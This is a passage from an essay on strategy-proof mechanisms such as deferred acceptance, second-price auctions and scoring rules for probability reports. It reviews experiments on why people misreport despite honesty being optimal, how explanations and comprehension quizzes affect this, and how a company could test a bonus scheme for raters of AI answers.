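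A full proof also has to allow for chain reactions, since one application can push out another applicant, who then pushes out a third. A shorter argument starts with the set of hospitals an applicant could get. The hospitals' preferences and the other applicants' lists determine this set, and the applicant's own list cannot change it. The applicant gets whichever hospital in the set they ranked highest. An honest list therefore gets them their favorite hospital in the set, whatever the others do, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

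### Applicants who misreport anyway

A version of this rule assigns graduates of American medical schools to their first jobs. According to Li, the program prominently advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order of preference. Yet in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Rees-Jones reports a survey at 23 medical schools in which 17 percent of graduating students said their list had not been truthful. Only 5 percent of students gave strategy as the reason, so some of the others who misreported may have had personal reasons, such as a partner's job. But *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy Proof Environment* compared survey answers with observed misreports in another matching system and found that surveys understate the problem.

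Personal reasons are less likely to explain misreporting in an experiment with money at stake. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 medical students a similar matching task immediately after the real match, and 23% misreported their preferences. A later analysis of more than 1,700 students and 66 interviews, summarized in INFORMS's *Fair Matching Systems Can Still Produce Unequal Outcomes, New Research Finds*, found that some students had ranked programs they liked less above ones they preferred because they thought this would improve their chances.

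The mistake seems to start early. *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 140 third-year students at one medical school, and 63% said their view of their own competitiveness would influence their list at least moderately. These are highly educated people making one of the most important choices of their careers, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

### Five descriptions of the same rule

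*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a better explanation would help. In the experiment, 542 paid participants, about half of them at Cornell and the rest online, ranked four prizes worth different amounts of money, each competing with three computerized participants. Everyone played the same ten rounds under deferred acceptance, and only the explanation and training beforehand differed.

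The "steps" group learned how deferred acceptance works and practiced carrying it out on screen. The "menu" group learned that the other participants' rankings would determine which prizes each person could obtain, and that each person would receive the prize in their set that they had ranked highest. The "menu with steps" group also learned how to work out that set. The "definition" group read the textbook definition in plain English: the prize you get by submitting a ranking is always at least as high on that ranking as the prize any other ranking would get you. The last group learned only that the process is meant to give people prizes they rank highly.

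None of the explanations advised people how to rank the prizes, so the experiment tests what people understood. Telling people that honesty pays would mainly test whether they trust the researchers.

After the ten rounds, participants answered 18 questions about whether honesty was best. Thirteen were abstract, such as whether a different ranking could have won them a particular prize. The other five were practical, such as whether they might sometimes have to rank the most valuable prize second or lower.

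| Explanation | Average score on the 18 questions | People with at least 17 correct | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 56% | 5% | 56% |
| Menu with steps | 58% | 12% | 50% |
| Menu | 71% | 28% | 59% |
| Definition | 62% | 6% | 53% |
| Almost none | 54% | 2% | 48% |

The training in the steps worked. In the last and hardest exercise, 76 percent of the steps group found the correct allocation without help on their first attempt. Yet this group did no better on the questions about honesty than people who had learned almost nothing. More than half of them got all five practical questions wrong, which someone guessing at random would do only 3 percent of the time. They evidently had a definite but backwards belief about how to earn the most.

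Adding the steps to the menu explanation made it worse. People who learned both were given the whole argument for honesty, but only 44 percent completed the hardest exercise correctly at the first attempt, and their score on the honesty questions fell to 58 percent. The extra detail may have hidden the one fact that mattered. The definition group also scored lower than the menu group, even though its explanation was logically equivalent and its exercises were almost identical. This suggests that the menu group did well because of how its explanation described the rule, not just because it had practiced similar questions.

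Honest behavior changed less than understanding did. The menu group ranked the prizes honestly 11 percentage points more often than the group with almost no explanation, a difference of roughly two and a half standard errors. Gonczarowski and colleagues found that small gains in understanding made no difference to honesty until people understood the point well. Participants who scored below 75 percent on the questions ranked honestly in 46 percent of rounds, compared with 83 percent for those who scored higher. In the menu group, 43 percent of people scored above that threshold, compared with 5 percent of those with almost no explanation. If those two rates of honesty applied in both groups, the menu group would rank honestly 62 percent of the time and the other group 48 percent, which is close to what happened.

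This calculation does not prove that understanding caused the honesty. The questions came after the ten rounds, so people who had ranked honestly out of habit may have given answers that fit what they had done. People who score well on tests may also do better at the task for other reasons, although the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for attention, reasoning ability and demographics.

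The experiment also deliberately made honest ranking look unattractive by often making the most valuable prize seem hard to get, so its rates of honest ranking are not estimates of the rates in real markets. But pessimism about hard-to-get prizes does not explain all the mistakes. Participants failed to rank their most valuable prize first 34 percent of the time even when they had the highest priority for it, which meant that ranking it first would have guaranteed it.

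### Quizzes on the rules and quizzes on the best choice

An auction experiment in Osaka separated the two kinds of knowledge more clearly. In *Toward an Understanding of Dominated Bidding in a Vickrey Auction Experiment* (Serizawa, Shimada and Tse, 2024), 184 students bid for two identical items in a version of the second-price auction. Winners paid their rivals' highest losing bids, so bidding each item's value was a dominant strategy.

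All the students first took a quiz on the rules, and most got every question right. They then took one of two further quizzes. One asked only whether particular bids would earn or lose money. The other also asked which of six pairs of bids would earn the most. Bidding the items' true values was always a correct answer, and it was the only one in the final question, which covered three different sets of rival bids. Some students bid against other students and some against a computer that drew its bids at random.

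| Rivals | Second quiz | Honest bids, all students | Honest bids, perfect scorers | Honest bids, other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Gains and losses | 25% | 25% | 28% |
| Students | Best bids | 49% | 52% | 42% |
| Computers | Gains and losses | 33% | 34% | 25% |
| Computers | Best bids | 62% | 75% | 17% |

The quiz on the best bids almost doubled the rate of honest bidding, starting in the first round. Each additional correct answer on that quiz was associated with about 8 percentage points more honest bidding. Scores on the quiz about gains and losses were unrelated to honest bidding. A company that checks whether its raters understand the scheme by asking them to calculate a few payments is therefore using the less informative kind of quiz.

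Quizzes on a rule can still be worth having. Every student in the Osaka experiment took one, so we can't tell how they would have bid without it. In a Melbourne study, *Experimental guidance for eliciting beliefs with the Stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism*, Burfurd and Wilkening (2018) gave only some participants a quiz. A computer picked one of two buckets and showed participants a ball from it. Under the kind of BDM mechanism that Sun used, they then reported how likely it was that the ball came from the first bucket. The correct answer was always 33 or 67 percent.

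Reports were off by an average of 11 percentage points when people took a quiz first and 20 points when they didn't. Without the quiz, 26 percent of reports were exactly 0 or 100, perhaps because people thought they were supposed to name the bucket instead of saying how likely it was. The quiz took about two and a half minutes and prevented most of these errors. The group without a quiz had only about 30 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

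In the same study, the wording of the explanation mattered much less. Burfurd and Wilkening gave each of 125 people one of three explanations: a detailed description of the mechanism, an analogy with drawing chips from a bag, or a list of choices between two bets. The three groups were about equally accurate, but the analogy took 14 minutes, compared with 18 for the description and 20 for the list. Everyone also took a quiz, which may have corrected misunderstandings that one of the explanations had left.

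The results from Osaka and Melbourne are consistent if a quiz on the rules catches people who mistake the task for another, while a quiz on the best choice helps people who understand the task but can't see what to do. Passing a quiz on the rules is little evidence that someone can see the best choice, as the people who learned the steps of deferred acceptance showed.

### What other checks can detect

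Attention checks find people who are not reading. In the matching experiment, Gonczarowski and colleagues found that more attentive participants understood more and benefited more from the menu explanation. But an attention check would have passed many participants who had the wrong idea about honesty, because they could carry out deferred acceptance correctly, which takes attention.

People's own ratings of their understanding are even less useful. Of the Osaka students who bid against other students without seeing the questions on the best bids, 79 percent said they had understood the rules thoroughly. They probably had, but they bid honestly only a quarter of the time. The Pittsburgh students who saw their payoffs felt more confident about the scheme but reported less truthfully. Raters may therefore need another explanation even if they say they understand.

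A calculator can improve reports without a comprehension test, as it did in Pittsburgh. It works best for people who enter their true beliefs and compare several reports. It can also help people look for a profitable lie, so a designer should first make sure that no lie is profitable.

Practice with feedback has a mixed record. Honest bidding hardly changed over 20 rounds in Osaka. The only clear improvement, about 4 percentage points, was among students who bid against computers and had scored perfectly on the quiz about the best bids. In the matching experiment, which gave little feedback, honesty rose by 1.6 points per round in the menu group but showed no strong trend in most of the other groups. Serizawa and colleagues suggest that experience helps only once people understand why honesty is best. The Melbourne study is a partial exception, because many people who had skipped the quiz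 began with reports of 0 or 100 and later moved toward the right answer. But their first mistake was large, which made it easier to notice than a bid that is slightly too high.

Items with known answers directly measure whether raters report honestly. If the screen shows 80 percent and a rater enters 70, the report is wrong, even if the rater claims to have understood. But a rater can copy the number without understanding anything, just as a seller could ask $2 because that was the number on the card. Golden questions avoid this problem because answering them takes skill.

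Having people choose directly among the payoffs tests the rule itself, and the binarized scoring rule failed this test. A designer can run the test on a small group before launch. If the rule fails, there is little point in writing a better quiz for it.

### When a quiz gives away the answer

The Osaka quiz on the best bids taught students as well as testing them. A student who noticed that bids equal to the items' values kept being correct could bid that way in the auction without knowing why it worked. Serizawa and colleagues avoided giving explicit advice so that students would not bid honestly just to please them. But a question whose only correct answer is the honest bid is close to advice, and students also received the answer key and an explanation before the auction.

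Plain advice had a similar effect in an earlier experiment with the same kind of auction. Masuda and colleagues, whose design the Osaka study followed, raised honest bidding from 20 to 47 percent by advising people to bid their true values. The similar gains make it hard to attribute the quiz's whole effect to understanding, though they don't show that the quiz and the advice worked in the same way.

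Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the quiz. A company that only wants honest ratings may be happy to coach its raters. A researcher who wants to know whether people understand a mechanism should put the questions after the task, as Gonczarowski and colleagues did, and include situations that the training did not cover. But the task may then influence the answers.

Coaching also has to be correct. Teaching raters that honesty earns them the most is accurate for a proper scoring rule, but it would be false for the candy game, where players earned more by all making the same claim. A quiz on that game that marked "be honest" as the right answer would test obedience rather than understanding of the incentives.

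### Whom a comprehension check removes

Researchers often drop people who fail a comprehension check, and companies can turn them away before they start. This makes the remaining data look better, but it can mislead.

Excluding participants who fail a comprehension check can distort the results when the groups in an experiment take different checks. Among the Osaka students who bid against computers, the questions about the best bids raised honest bidding by 28 percentage points. If Serizawa and colleagues had kept only students with perfect scores, the increase would have appeared to be 41 points. They would have removed 3 of 43 students from the other group and 11 of 48 from the group with the harder quiz, and those 11 bid honestly only 17 percent of the time. The larger figure therefore combines the effect of the quiz with the effect of removing students it didn't help.

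A strict check could also change whose opinions a company collects, because people who fail may differ from those who pass in ways that affect the labels. Rees-Jones found that strategic misreporting was more common among men, among students with lower grades and in the most competitive specialties. In the matching experiment, online participants understood less than those at Cornell and gained less from the explanations.

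Suppose 60 percent of a company's raters belong to group A, where 20 percent find an AI system's reply condescending, and 40 percent belong to group B, where 50 percent do. Overall, 32 percent of raters find it condescending. If 90 percent of group A but only 50 percent of group B pass the comprehension check, and the company drops everyone who fails, group B's share of the raters falls to 27 percent and the share who find the reply condescending falls to about 28 percent. The company could give group B's answers more weight, but that works only if, within each group, the raters who passed have the same opinions as those who failed.

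Retraining avoids some of this. In most of the exercises in the matching experiment, people who answered wrongly tried again until they were right, or received the answer after three attempts, and then carried on. Researchers can still use the first answers to see who had trouble, without removing anyone. Removing people makes more sense when they are not reading at all, because their reports don't reflect their opinions.

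A strict comprehension check can select for people who are better able to exploit the payments. The players in the candy game had passed a quiz on the payments, and many of them used what they knew to coordinate on dishonest claims. People who failed the quiz might have been less able to do so.

### Simpler mechanisms or longer explanations

When an explanation fails, a designer can change the mechanism instead. In 2017, Li proposed a standard called *obvious strategy-proofness*. At every point where a participant could stop being honest, the worst result from staying honest must be at least as good as the best result from deviating. A participant can see this without working out what the others might do. The ascending auction meets the standard. If an item is worth $40 to a bidder and the price is $30, the bidder can't lose money by staying in until $40, and gets nothing by quitting.

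Both the second-price auction and the binarized scoring rule fail the test. In the auction, someone who bids honestly may win nothing, while someone who bids higher may win at a low price. Under the scoring rule, someone who honestly reports 80 percent can end up with a smaller chance of the prize than a report of 50 percent guarantees.

Li's standard, obvious strategy-proofness, doesn't always identify what people find easy. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) describes a game in which two players each pick a whole number from 0 up to a limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and each player earns their own number plus 11 times the other player's. Picking 10 is plainly best, because each step up adds one point whatever the other player does. But the game fails Li's standard, because 10 might earn only 10 points if the other player picks 0, while 0 might earn 110 if the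 other player picks 10. Chess meets the standard for White if White has a winning strategy, even though that strategy is hard to find.

Zhang's explanation for the easy game is that people can compare each choice with the one next to it. Suppose an item is worth $3.50 to a bidder in a second-price auction with whole-dollar bids, where a tie means no sale. The best bid is $4. Comparing $4 with $3 means considering only one rival bid, because the two lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is $3. Comparing $4 with $7 means considering three ($4, $5 and $6). A bidder who keeps moving to a better neighboring bid will end up at $4.

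This suggests that a designer might gain a lot from presentation alone. In a 2022 experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch that Zhang discusses, bidders submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising clock carry it out. The rules were still those of the second-price auction, but the display closed about half of the gap in honest bidding between that auction and an ascending auction in which bidders could see their rivals leave. Letting people bid as the price rose, which is what makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, closed only a further 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. Seeing rivals leave accounted for most of the rest. Part of the clock's benefit may have come from feedback, since bidders watched the consequences of their bids.

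An older experiment suggests the same thing. *The control of game form recognition in experiments*, by Chou, McConnell and colleagues, describes a game in which two people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two-thirds of their average wins. If they choose 30 and 60, the average is 45 and the target is 30. The lower number always wins because the target is below the midpoint between the two choices. Choosing 0 is therefore a dominant strategy, but many people choose something else.

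Chou and colleagues found that some participants had not grasped how choices led to payoffs when the instructions were abstract. When they turned the game into an equivalent one in a familiar setting, people did choose the dominant strategy. Some researchers had taken the earlier failure to choose it as evidence that people can't think strategically. A familiar setting can also mislead, so the familiar game must have the same best choice as the original. The card sellers who seemed to have a first-price auction in mind may have been misled in this way.

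A price list is the closest counterpart to these simpler designs for probability reports. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) recommends presenting the BDM mechanism as a list of choices between two options instead of as a kind of auction. Someone who believes the event has an 80 percent chance only has to see that betting on it is better than a 79 percent chance of the same prize and worse than an 81 percent chance.

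In Melbourne, the list did not improve overall accuracy, though it produced fewer reports of 0 or 100 than the other formats. Making each row a simple choice doesn't help people who make a mistake elsewhere in the task. After seeing a dark ball, for which the correct answer was 67 percent, people using the list reported 33 percent in 17 percent of cases, perhaps because they had lost track of the ball's color while working through the choices.

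Some rules can't be made obviously strategy-proof. Gonczarowski and colleagues note that deferred acceptance can't be, except under very restrictive priorities. A designer who has to keep such a rule can still state the property that makes honesty safe. *Engineering Simplicity* tested this on AI agents with short statements of the key property, such as that a bid in a second-price auction decides whether the bidder wins but not what they pay. These statements substantially improved the agents' behavior without any change in format. The menu explanation, the closest human equivalent, was also short. Both results support briefly stating why honesty is safe rather than describing the whole procedure.

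### A test for a rating project

A company that collects probability ratings could test its own bonus scheme by randomly assigning, say, 360 raters to three equal groups and asking all of them for their best estimates. Each rater would report how likely each of 40 AI answers is to be correct, and experts would have checked those answers beforehand. The company would mix in 12 items with known probabilities. For example, it might tell raters that 80 of 100 stored answers are correct and that the computer has drawn one at random, then ask for the chance that it is correct. The known probabilities could be 10, 20, 30, 70, 80 and 90 percent, each used twice.

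Each rater in the flat-pay group receives an extra $8.50 whatever they report. Each rater in the assurance group can win $10 under the binarized rule, based on one item drawn at random, and learns only that an accurate report gives the best chance of winning. Raters in the full-explanation group get the same rule and assurance, but also see the chance of winning for every report, when the answer is correct and when it is wrong. An honest rater would win roughly 85 percent of the time on the known items, so average pay should be similar in all three groups.

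For the known items, the company should record the size and direction of each error. If the probability is 80 percent, a report of 70 counts as 10 points toward the center and a report of 90 as 10 points away from it. A rater who makes both mistakes has an average error of 10 points but no average shift. If raters' average shifts have a standard deviation of 8 points, about 112 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between groups. The standard deviation is a guess, and the company could measure it in a small pilot.

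| Result | Most likely meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| On known items, the full-explanation group is closer to 50 percent than the assurance group | The payoff numbers encourage hedging or confuse raters | Withhold the numbers or change the display |
| On known items, the full-explanation group is further from 50 percent | Raters think the rule rewards boldness | Show an example in which exaggeration lowers the overall chance of winning |
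| The full-explanation group makes larger errors in both directions | The explanation confuses or distracts raters | Shorten it or use a simpler mechanism |
| Both bonus groups beat flat pay on the AI answers and match it on known items | The bonus scheme makes raters work harder without distorting their reports | Keep the bonus and the cheaper explanation |
| All groups are accurate on known items but too confident about the AI answers | Raters overestimate their own judgment | Give feedback on the rating task |
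| The groups do equally well on everything | The bonus scheme adds little | Pay a flat fee |

The assurance and full-explanation groups differ only in the information they receive, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing the assurance group with the flat-pay group, which differs in both the message and the money. If the assurance group does better, the company could test whether it needs the bonus at all by adding a fourth group that receives flat pay and a strong request for accuracy.

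A finding of no difference also needs a margin. With 120 people per group and the same standard deviation, the 95 percent confidence interval for a difference in average shift would extend about 2 points either way. The company could rule out a large distortion but not a small one. Results could also conflict, for instance if the full explanation pulled raters' reports of known probabilities toward 50 percent but made raters more accurate about the AI answers. In that case, accuracy about the AI answers should count for more, since the company is paying for those ratings.

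Questions about the best strategy should come at the end, so that they don't coach anyone, and the main analysis should include the people who get them wrong. To help find out whether the full explanation harms only those who can't follow it, the company could also give everyone a short test of reasoning with probabilities before the random assignment. It could then compare people with similar scores across all three groups, which Sun could not do.
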